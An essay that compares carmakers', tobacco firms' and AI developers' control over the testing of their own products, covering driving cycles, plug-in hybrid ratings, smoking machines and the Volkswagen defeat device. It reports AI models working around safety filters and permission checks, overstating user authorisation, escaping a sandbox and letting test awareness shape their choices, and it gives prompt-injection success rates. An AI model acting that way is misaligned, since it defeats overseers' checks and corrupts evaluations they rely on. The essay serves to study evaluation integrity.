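# Industry-designed product tests as precedents for measuring AI safety

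## How a firm can shape the test of its own product

In many industries the company that makes a product also designs, runs or pays for the tests by which regulators and buyers judge it. Carmakers prepare the sample vehicles for emissions tests on rollers, and if the samples pass, the model gets type approval, the official permission to sell it. Drug companies plan and pay for most of the clinical trials that regulators see. Companies that sell bonds pay the agencies that rate those bonds. All three arrangements are decades old. They have all failed publicly and have since been reformed, and researchers have measured how well the reforms worked.

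Companies that build AI models now work in much the same way. Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something harmful, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon, or tends to do something harmful, such as deceiving its user. The developer then publishes the results in a system card, a report that comes out with the model and can run past 200 pages. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Two years later, her complaint still applies to most of the testing, though outsiders now do some of the most interesting parts.

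### The steps of a test

A product test breaks down into seven jobs. Whoever holds one of them can improve the result without telling a lie.

1. Someone decides what to measure. A firm can pick the quality in which its product is strong, or the harm it has already fixed, and leave the awkward one alone.
2. Someone sets the conditions. Temperature, dose, time limit and the wording of a question all have a range of defensible values, and the product usually does better at one end of the range.
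3. Someone supplies the specimen. It may be an unusually well-prepared example, or a version that differs from the one customers get.
4. Someone runs the test, and in doing so makes small decisions about when to restart a failed run or discard an odd reading. An employee knows which way the employer hopes those decisions will fall.
5. Someone chooses which results to publish. A firm that has run ten tests can report the best four, accurately.
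6. Someone picks and pays the judge. A firm can hire a judge with a lenient record, and judges who want more work know it.
7. Someone decides what follows from a fail. The party that sets the pass mark can put it where the product already stands. The party that interprets the score can find reasons to set a bad one aside.

### Optimisation, selection and fraud

People tend to call all of this cheating, which runs together three kinds of conduct that need different remedies.

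Permitted optimisation means changing the product or its preparation to score better on a test without breaking the rules. The published score is true, but it becomes a worse guide to how the product behaves in use. Suppose a test gives 80% of its marks for coding ability and 20% for safety, while users care about the two equally. Ten extra points of coding ability raise the test score by eight points, and ten extra points of safety raise it by two, though either improvement raises the product's worth to users by five. A firm guided by the score will spend its money on coding, even if nobody there intends to be dishonest.

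In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with six developers, 51 groups of consumers and a series of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that yield a score. Each benchmark and each consumer group weights six abilities differently, and the developers gradually learn from their scores what the benchmarks reward. Benchmark scores and consumer satisfaction diverge, even though the simulation contains no instruction to cheat. Keeping a benchmark's questions and weights secret narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because the researchers set the consumers' weights by hand, the simulation is evidence that the mechanism can work but provides little evidence of the size of its effect in the real market.

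In selective choice, a firm leaves its product unchanged and picks the most favourable of several honest tests, conditions, results or judges to show the public. Random error alone is enough for this to raise the published score. If a model's true score is 70 and each run of the test has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will average about 73, which the firm can truthfully report as the result of a real run. Dave and colleagues took this habit for granted in their simulation, where a new measurement replaces the published score only if it is higher.

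A firm commits fraud when it makes a false statement or conceals something the rules require it to disclose. Inventing data is fraud. Volkswagen also committed fraud by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

The lines between optimisation, selection and fraud are not always sharp. A developer that trains its model on thousands of problems resembling those in a public test is optimising. Most people would call it fraud if the developer trained on the test's leaked answers without saying so, and many cases fall in between. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one kind of conduct may leave the others untouched. A test that comes closer to real use makes optimisation less harmful, since the firm can then score well only by building a better product, but it does not stop a firm from running the test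 ten times and reporting the best score. Fines deter fraud, but they do not deter optimisation or selection as long as no rule forbids them, and the illegal distortions may not be the large ones.

### Why the maker writes the test

One reason for firms to write their own tests, apart from gaming them, is that they hold evidence nobody else can get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, includes findings from monitoring the model at work inside the company. On rare occasions the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper programs with permission checks switched off. All this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. At a rate of one in 10,000, an outsider would need about 30,000 realistic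 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Often, too, no public test exists. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI wrote its own evaluation, Bio-Probe, to test whether its GPT-6.2 Astra model could predict which biological hypotheses an experiment would support. The test needed experiments whose outcomes the model could not have learned, so OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A published version would soon lose its value, since later models could learn the answers.

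AI developers have better grounds for secrecy than firms in most industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for far more outside scrutiny of developers but accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. Outside testing would also need to be fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for the 5.1 models. At that pace, an outside body that needed six months to reach a verdict would be judging a product the developer had already replaced.

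These are good reasons for the maker to help write the test, and nobody else can supply the specimen. They are much weaker reasons for the maker to choose which results appear or where the pass mark lies, because the firm could share any inside knowledge needed for those choices with an outsider under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories on such terms. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how this has turned out in other industries.

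### Who does what for a model in late 2026

Anthropic's September card is a fair example of current practice, and it is more complete than law or custom would require in most industries. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two forms of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users.

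Anthropic decided what to measure. The card covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and the model's welfare. For the most serious risks, the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote itself, and a framework for complying with Californian and European law.

Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations in-house. It wrote several of the important ones: its standard set of harmful requests, an automated audit that looks for misaligned behaviour, and an evaluation of how well the model can conduct a covert influence campaign. Other tests came from outside, such as a benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model that reads it. When an outsider writes a test, the developer has less influence over its design, but a developer that runs the test still controls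 the conditions and the reporting.

Outsiders ran a smaller share of the tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk is low. Another testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

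The choice of which version to test matters more for a model than for a car, because one set of weights (the numbers that training fixes) can yield several products. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model is capable of and Fable to learn what the public would encounter. For some tests it used a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. Anthropic states in the card which version it used in each section, and the choices look sensible, but they affect the results, as do the test conditions. Without special instructions, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On Anthropic's website, where the model also receives written safety instructions, it handled such requests better. Both results are correct, but a less candid firm could have published only the second.

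Anthropic set its own two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed the first threshold but not the second.

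In the influence-campaign test, the helpful-only variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic, which had also written the test, set the range and produced the score, classed the result as inconclusive. It reasoned that the test appears saturated (scores are so near the top that they no longer separate a capable model from a very capable one) and that the people whom the model tried to influence were simulated. Both points may well be right. But the simulated people were part of the design before anyone ran the test, and Anthropic might not have called a low score inconclusive for the same reason.

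Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has reviewed many such documents, makes a related complaint about the successor model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Scores on the biology tests went up, and Anthropic decided that they had not gone up enough for CB-2, but it did not state what score would have been enough, so outsiders have no number to check the decision against. Mowshowitz agrees with this decision and thinks most such decisions are good, but rejects one about the automation of AI research.

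Developers sometimes reach unfavorable conclusions about their own models. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, a level defined in the company's own Preparedness Framework that none of its earlier models had reached. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that it would offer more limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. A threshold that a developer sets for itself can therefore constrain what it does, but it is harder to know whether it would still do so if the commercial cost were much higher.

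The developer also decides what to publish, and omissions are difficult for outsiders to spot. One has been found in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic disclosed there that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, readings of the model's internal state indicated that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. The ability to tell a test from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to know how far to trust the rest of the audit.

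OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups capability tests under the company's own High and Critical thresholds, but outside testers had a real part in checking the model. One was SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk and wrote the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

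In those weeks SecureBio found that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI sent a new variant that refused every request on the same test. With the full production safeguards on, the model had refused throughout. The outside testing was useful because it led OpenAI to address a weakness before release. But OpenAI had also replaced the variant halfway through, after learning which test it was failing, and a perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new one.

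The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) controls more of the steps in testing itself. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it used Zero Energy, its own simulated company network, which had no deliberately built way in. Both models found a way to break in. AISI chose the task, ran it and published the result two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. But it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and only the developer of a closed model can provide that version.

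Outside evaluations are still the smaller part of AI safety testing. In the alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sections on evaluations by AISI and the testing group Apollo Research fill two or three of about two dozen pages. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short independent finding can outweigh a long internal one. The terms of access matter more. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Evaluators may also depend on developers for money.

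Carmakers, drug companies and bond issuers have controlled these steps, and governments, courts and medical journals have tried to take some of that control away. A few of these reforms worked well, while others only moved the problem to a different step, and researchers have measured the effects in several cases. Which of the reforms would make an AI developer's measurements of its own models more trustworthy?

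## Setting the test conditions: driving cycles and smoking machines

The choice of test conditions can change a result by a few per cent or by a factor of five, and the effect is best documented in the car industry. European drivers have logged their cars' fuel use for 25 years, and since 2021 meters in new cars have recorded it automatically. Researchers can compare both records with the official figures, which come from laboratory tests.

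### The test on rollers

In an emissions test, the car stands on rollers. A driver follows a driving cycle, a fixed pattern of speed over time, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The old European cycle, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), took just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km. The car averaged about 34 km/h and stood still for roughly a quarter of the time. Carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions rise and fall with fuel use, so the same test gives the official CO2 figure and the advertised fuel consumption.

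A car on rollers meets no wind, so the rollers have to supply the resistance of both road and air. Engineers measure this resistance with a coast-down test, in which they drive a car up to speed on a track, put it in neutral and time how quickly it slows. They then program the result, called the road load, into the rollers. Favourable conditions during the track test can therefore lower the official CO2 figure for every car of that model.

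The NEDC rules left carmakers room in this step and in several others.

| Setting | What the NEDC allowed | Why it lowers the CO2 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Road load | A carefully prepared car, on a good track in good weather | The rollers push back less |
| Test mass | A car without optional extras, carrying only 100 kg | A lighter car needs less energy to speed up |
| Tyres | Partly worn tyres that roll easily | Less energy goes into bending the rubber |
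| Temperature | Anything from 20 to 30°C | Warm oil flows easily, and a cold engine burns more fuel |
| Battery | A full battery at the start, which could run down during the test | The engine does less work to recharge it |
| Tolerances | Small departures from the set speed, and a declared figure up to 4% below the measured one | Smoother driving saves fuel, and the 4% is free |

Each of these effects can be small and still add up. If six settings each cut measured CO2 by 3%, together they would lower the official figure by 17%, and emissions under ordinary settings would exceed that figure by 20%.

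In *From laboratory to road*, Mock, Tietge and colleagues (2014) concluded that carmakers were increasingly using such "flexibilities", and stressed that the rules permitted them. They also blamed technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car halts, does very well in a test where the car is stationary for a quarter of the time. A third cause, outside the carmakers' control, was that drivers were using more air conditioning, which the test left out.

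Tax incentives seem to have widened the gap between official and real emissions. In the Netherlands, where cars with very low official CO2 emissions were exempt from tax, Mock and colleagues found an especially wide gap for those cars. The rules permitted all of this optimisation, and it did not need the hidden software that Volkswagen used to get around the separate limits on nitrogen oxides.

### Who wrote the cycles

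Working groups at the UN Economic Commission for Europe in Geneva developed the NEDC and its successor, the WLTP (Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure). Government officials had the votes, but carmakers' associations took part in the discussions. WLTPfacts.eu (2017), the European car industry's information site, described the NEDC as an outdated 1980s design, welcomed the new test and noted that carmakers had been "contributing actively" to it. Officials would have struggled without the carmakers, since few other people run such tests every day.

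So carmakers did not fight for the old cycle. They had more at stake in what would happen to the EU's CO2 targets, which limit the average official emissions of all the new cars a company sells in a year. LeRaffl, a pseudonymous blogger, explains in *Good on Paper* (2026) that a company pays €95 for each g/km over its target, multiplied by the number of cars it registers. A company that registers a million cars and misses by 5 g/km owes €475 million. Legislators had written the targets for the NEDC, and carmakers wanted a conversion that would make them no harder to meet under the WLTP. Mock and colleagues had warned against a conversion that made allowance for the NEDC's loopholes, because it would undo most of the improvement.

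The changeover also gave carmakers a reason to report higher emissions for a while. The EU set its targets for 2025 and later as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point measured under the WLTP. With a required cut of 15%, a starting point of 110 g/km gives a target of 93.5 g/km, and 115 gives nearly 98. T&E (Transport & Environment, a campaign group) accused carmakers of lowering their last NEDC figures, raising their first WLTP figures, or both, and cited a European Commission paper that had raised the possibility of inflated WLTP figures. If the accusation is right, the new test was less realistic than its results in the first years suggested.

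### The gap since 2001

Most of the long record comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares these logs with the official figures and reports the gap, the percentage by which real CO2 emissions exceed official ones. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) contains the latest version of the series. The gap was 4% for cars registered in 2001 and peaked at about 37% for cars registered in 2016.

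People who log their fuel are not typical drivers, and may be unusually thrifty or unusually dissatisfied with their cars. But as Mock and colleagues argued, this bias should stay about the same from year to year, so it cannot explain a ninefold rise.

The EU brought in the WLTP from September 2017. Its cycle is longer and faster than the NEDC's, with shorter stops and a heavier test car. For a time, new cars approved under each test were on sale, so the two could be compared within a single year. In an earlier report also called *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) found a gap of 32.7% for 2018 cars measured against NEDC figures and 7.7% against WLTP figures. The new conditions had removed about three-quarters of the gap, but by 2022 the WLTP gap had risen to 14.1%.

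The gap initially fell by more than engineers had reason to expect. TNO (2016), a Dutch research institute, had estimated that the WLTP's higher speeds, higher test weight and stricter tyre rules would account for less than half of the gap. It had also concluded that no test protocol could ensure realistic figures by itself, and that regulators would have to keep monitoring cars on the road. Inflated early WLTP figures would explain both the small gap in 2018 and part of its later growth, but so would engineers gradually learning how to do well on the new test.

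Researchers' own settings also affect the results. To convert litres of fuel into grams of CO2, Dornoff and colleagues used 23.4 g/km of CO2 for each litre of petrol per 100 km. Díaz and colleagues switched to the European Commission's figure of 22.78, which alone would reduce a 14% gap to about 11%. They also changed other steps, and their newer series still has a gap of about 8% in 2018 but only 12% in 2023. The gap did grow, but the estimated increase depends partly on the analyst's choices.

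### Meters inside the cars

The EU responded with in-use testing, which measures a product after sale under the conditions people use it in. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a device that records their lifetime fuel use and distance driven. Carmakers read the device wirelessly or during servicing, and since 2023 government inspectors have read it at roadworthiness tests.

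Díaz and colleagues analysed these readings for about 8 million cars. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap based on drivers' logs for the same years was 5 to 7 percentage points lower.

Company cars are the most likely reason for the difference, although Díaz and colleagues call the reason unclear. Spritmonitor.de covers mainly private cars, while the meters cover both private and company cars. Employees who don't pay for their own fuel have little reason to save it, and earlier work put the gap for company cars about 8 points above that for private ones. Companies register about 60% of new cars in Europe, so a mixed fleet would show a gap nearly 5 points higher than private cars alone, which would explain most of the difference.

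The first data from the meters were unrepresentative. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) used data from 617,000 cars, 43% of them from Ford's main European company and Mercedes-Benz. Most carmakers had sent usable data for fewer than 5% of the cars they registered in 2021. Heavy cars were over-represented, and the gap for petrol and diesel cars was 21%. As more readings arrived, the estimate for cars registered in 2021 settled near 18%. The European Environment Agency's latest release covers 9.9 million cars and vans. A carmaker could still distort the record by sending its data late, but this is much harder than choosing a warm day for the test.

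The Commission estimates that the change of test roughly halved the gap, which had reached about 40% by 2017. But Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28% while real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding electric cars, the official average fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%, so nearly all the reduction that carmakers reported for cars with engines occurred only in laboratory tests.

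### The carmakers' reply

Carmakers answer that no laboratory test can match every driver. Ferrari tells buyers on its *849 testarossa* page that the WLTP cannot account for each person's driving style, so a difference will remain. Regulators agree. The European Commission had expected a gap of about 16% under the WLTP, because a laboratory cannot reproduce everything that happens on a road. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, lists driving style, accessories and extra weight as reasons a driver's result may differ in its guidance, *The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP)*. It adds that the official figures can still be used to compare similar models.

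This is true, and it explains a constant gap. For it to explain the growth from 4% to 37%, Europeans would need to have become far more wasteful drivers in 15 years, and Mock and colleagues saw no sign of that.

The figures also work poorly for comparing cars, though they have been defended on that ground. Across 2021 to 2023, the average gap was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault, again without plug-in hybrids. At those averages, a Toyota and a Renault with the same official figure of 120 g/km would emit about 131 and 151 g/km on the road. Some of this difference may come from the kind of people who buy each make, but a buyer who trusted the label would still have thought the two cars emitted the same amount.

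Correcting afterwards for the gap between laboratory and road results is better than trying to make the laboratory test copy the road. ICCT researchers have proposed that regulators tighten a carmaker's future CO2 target in proportion to any growth in its gap. The carmaker would then gain nothing by optimising for the test. EU law requires the Commission to assess such a mechanism by the end of 2026, for use from 2030. Díaz and colleagues say the meters could support it from 2027.

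### One assumed number: plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when it runs down. Its official CO2 depends on how much of its driving the rules assume to be electric:

official CO2 = U × (electric-mode CO2) + (1 − U) × (engine-mode CO2)

The utility factor, U, is the share of distance a car is assumed to drive in electric mode. Suppose a car emits nothing in electric mode and 150 g/km in engine mode. With U = 0.8, its official figure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km. With U = 0.27, the same car's figure is 0.73 × 150, or about 110 g/km.

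The lower value is close to real use. In a 2026 policy brief from the Fraunhofer research organisation and the Öko-Institut, Plötz and colleagues used meter readings from about a million plug-in hybrids and put the true electric share at 27 to 31%. They also found that the formula's other input was wrong, because the regulations define "electric mode" as a mode in which the battery drains, and the engine often runs in that mode. Real cars burned 2.8 litres per 100 km in it, or about 65 g/km of CO2. Even an owner who charged the car at every opportunity would not get near the official figure.

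Díaz and colleagues put the gap between on-road and official test emissions at 265% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023. Data for cars registered in 2024 appeared this September, and T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports an average of 145 g/km on the road against 24 g/km in the test, a gap of about 500%.

According to Ariadne, a German research project, real fuel consumption rose only slightly between cars registered in 2021 and those registered in 2023, from about 6.0 to 6.2 litres per 100 km, while official consumption for petrol models fell from 1.7 to 1.25. One reason is that the rules set a higher U for cars with a longer electric range, assuming that a bigger battery means more electric driving. Carmakers fitted bigger batteries and the official figures fell, but drivers did not change their habits to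 match.

The EU decided in 2023 to correct U in two steps. The table applies each successive rule to the example car, which has an electric range of 60 km, and gives the average gap that Plötz and colleagues would expect for the real fleet under that rule.

| Rule | U at 60 km range | Official CO2 of the example car | Expected average gap, real fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | about 0.8 | 30 g/km | over 300% |
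| 2025–2026 | about 0.5 | 75 g/km | about 100% |
| Planned from 2027 | about 0.3 | 105 g/km | about 40% |

The cars in the measured data all predate the first correction, so the gap for newer models should be smaller. Carmakers have spent the past year trying to stop the second correction. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that their European association, ACEA, wanted it cancelled. The engine maker Horse, a venture of Renault and Geely, also opposed it. Horse Powertrain's *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry* warns of "dramatic consequences" for European industry. American carmakers had already won more time. InfluenceMap's study of lobbying, *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role*, notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency postponed its own correction from 2027 to 2031.

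On 28 November 2026, a day before the second step was due to take effect, the European Commission proposed to freeze U at its 2025 values until January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission said the freeze would give carmakers "temporary short-term flexibility" and time to invest, and that the 80 km condition would encourage longer electric ranges (Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The German carmakers' association welcomed the plan. Member states' representatives are due to vote on it on 8 December, according to LeRaffl, and the European Parliament can also object.

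For a car with an 80 km range that emits 150 g/km in engine mode, the 2025 rule gives an official figure of about 62 g/km, and the planned rule would give about 93. If such cars make up a tenth of a company's sales, the freeze lowers its fleet average by about 3 g/km. At a penalty of €95 per g/km, that could save a company that exceeds its limit nearly €300 on every car it sells.

Giving factories time to adjust is a legitimate reason to loosen the target, which the Commission could have done openly. The reasons it gave did not include the accuracy of the 2025 value of U. Meter data had shown that value to be wrong within three years of the first readings, but it may now stay in force until 2030.

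### The smoking machine

The conditions of the laboratory test for cigarettes misled people even more badly. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had tar measured by a machine that took one two-second, 35 ml puff a minute. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later adopted almost the same routine. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach, who studied ISO's tobacco committee in 2001, found that the industry had largely determined its standards through CORESTA, a research association of tobacco companies.

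Cigarette manufacturers learned to put rings of tiny holes in the filter. The smoking machine holds a cigarette by its end, so air flows in through the holes and dilutes the smoke, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes. Barclay, a brand sold as having 1 mg of tar, had air channels in its filter that smokers' lips closed. After rival companies complained, the FTC concluded in 1983 that a tar figure comparable with those of other brands would be between 3 and 7 mg.

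Besides blocked holes, the test did not account for how smokers adjust their puffing. They want a certain amount of nicotine, and when a cigarette gives them less, they take deeper and more frequent puffs. Users of low-tar brands did this, but the machine puffed every brand in the same way. Its figures were therefore not valid even for comparing brands, the one use that defenders of a laboratory test usually fall back on. Average machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by about two-thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence and found no convincing sign that the changes in design had meaningfully reduced disease.

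Canada added a harsher test, with 55 ml puffs twice a minute and every ventilation hole taped over. The tape removes the effect of the vents, but a machine on a fixed routine still cannot adjust its puffing to the cigarette as a smoker does. In 2008 the FTC withdrew its support for the old method, more than 40 years after endorsing it.

### Attempts, safeguards and effort in AI tests

People who attack an AI model also adapt, trying again if it refuses. A safety evaluation that allows only one attempt therefore has the same flaw as the smoking machine. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports results for one, ten and a hundred attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers hijacked the model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

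The company's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reported attack results with and without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of the attacks worked. Newer models have replaced both models, so the rates are out of date, but developers still choose the test conditions. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra also depended on whether the safeguards were on.

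A developer can make its model look safer in tests of dangerous capabilities by trying less hard to draw them out. In March 2026 AISI reported on how well models could carry out long simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and took no special skill. A developer that stopped at 10 million would report weaker capabilities, and could defend the limit as a reasonable way to save money.

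These swings are far larger than those the NEDC's tolerances allowed, and carmakers at least had to follow the same cycle. AI developers have no common rule for how many attempts to allow, which safeguards to switch off or how much computing to use, and they can change these choices from one card to the next. The right setting is also open to argument. A hundred attempts may be too many for a service that bans suspicious accounts but too few for a model whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the score at several settings, as Anthropic did for prompt injection, lets readers pick the one that fits their case.

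## Products that recognise the test: the Volkswagen defeat device

Readers learn little from a product's scores at several settings if it behaves differently whenever someone measures it. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that weakened emission controls in normal driving but left them working in the test. American law calls a part or program that does this a defeat device.

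### What clean exhaust would have cost

A diesel engine burns its fuel with more air than it needs. This saves fuel, but the hot, oxygen-rich flame produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog and aggravate asthma. Engineers can reduce NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, but then the engine makes more soot. The soot collects in a filter and has to be burned off every few hundred kilometres, and more soot wears the filter out sooner. According to a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the rules required 120,000.

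Carmakers can also remove NOx after it has left the engine. A NOx trap soaks up the gas for up to five minutes and then needs a burst of extra fuel to purge it. A urea system sprays fluid into the exhaust from a tank that needs refilling. *Catching Defeat Devices*, an ICCT report by Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), puts the cost for a two-litre car at about $360 for a trap and $800 for a urea system. Skipping the trap's purges can improve fuel economy by 2 to 5%, and tuning the engine to produce more NOx adds a similar improvement.

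From 2007 the United States cut its limit on NOx emissions from new cars by more than 90%. In a statement of facts filed with its 2017 plea agreement and published by the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its staff had realised they could not build a diesel that would both meet the new limit and attract enough American buyers. They borrowed the idea for the defeat-device software from Audi, a sister brand. In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues that it was "pure" cycle-beating and could not go into the American cars. Others objected that autumn, and a senior supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught.

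### How the software recognised a test

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the device from the code in the cars' engine computers and from the manufacturer's documentation, which circulates among people who tune cars for speed. In the version they describe most fully, it worked like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges are so wide (−50 to 140°C for the temperatures) that almost any car passes, and it begins the trip in test mode.
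2. The software then tracks how long the car has been moving and how far it has gone.
3. It compares these two numbers with up to ten stored profiles. Each profile sets a minimum and a maximum distance for every moment of the trip, and many of them closely follow a published driving cycle.
4. When the car has gone too far or not far enough for a profile, the software rules that profile out for the rest of the trip.
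5. Once it has ruled out every profile, the car leaves test mode.

Ten minutes into the old European cycle, a car has covered about 3 km. A commuter who has reached the motorway by then may have covered 10 km, farther than any official test would go in that time. The software can then end test mode, changing the fuel injection and feeding less exhaust back into the engine. Simpler checks, such as a timer and a count of engine revolutions, could also end test mode.

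The software only had to rule out a test before letting emissions rise. A car that stayed in its low-emission test mode on the road by mistake aroused no suspicion, while a car that left that mode in an official laboratory would have exposed the scheme. But around 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system.

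Two supervisors who heard this explanation told the engineers to destroy the document that illustrated it. The engineers then made the detector more precise. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode when the software detected a test. The software also monitored the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn when a car is tested on rollers. In firmware from December 2014, holding the wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for a second ruled out some of the test profiles. Volkswagen installed the steering check in older cars during maintenance and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

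### Searching the firmware

To find out how widely Volkswagen had used the device, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff. It searches engine software for the device's characteristic check of whether the distance driven lies between a lower and an upper limit for the same moment. It then extracts the limits and compares them with published test cycles. The researchers collected versions of the software (firmware images) from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car tuners.

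The researchers ran the program on 963 firmware images and completed the analysis of 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). It found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44%, and at least one profile was active in 333 of those. The images spanned eight years and more than a dozen models, but they were not a random sample, so 44% is not the share of Volkswagen's cars that had the device. Analysing an image took less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

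CurveDiff could find only the kind of device that its makers already understood. When the same researchers studied a Fiat 500X by hand, they found no stored cycles but did find a timer. One set of rules, labelled for the approval test, could trigger a purge of the NOx trap only during the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, and only until the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, a second set, labelled "real driving", triggered purges less often. The European test lasted 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied in 2016 that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and strictly speaking a timer does not detect one, but relies on the test being short.

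Both companies bought their engine computers from Bosch. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch supplied the functions, and the carmakers set the values, such as the limits for each profile or the length of the timer. A supplier could say it had sold a general tool, and a carmaker could say it had only adjusted some settings, though the labels in the Fiat documentation make the tool's purpose fairly plain. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* page lists charges in 2018 against one supplier, the German engineering firm IAV.

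### Three cars on Californian roads

Official laboratories missed the device for years because they repeated the test it was built to recognise. Regulators publish their driving cycles so that any laboratory can check a result and every carmaker faces the same test. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that American carmakers also had to test cars after sale, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year. Neither programme found a problem, and more tests of the same kind would not have found one.

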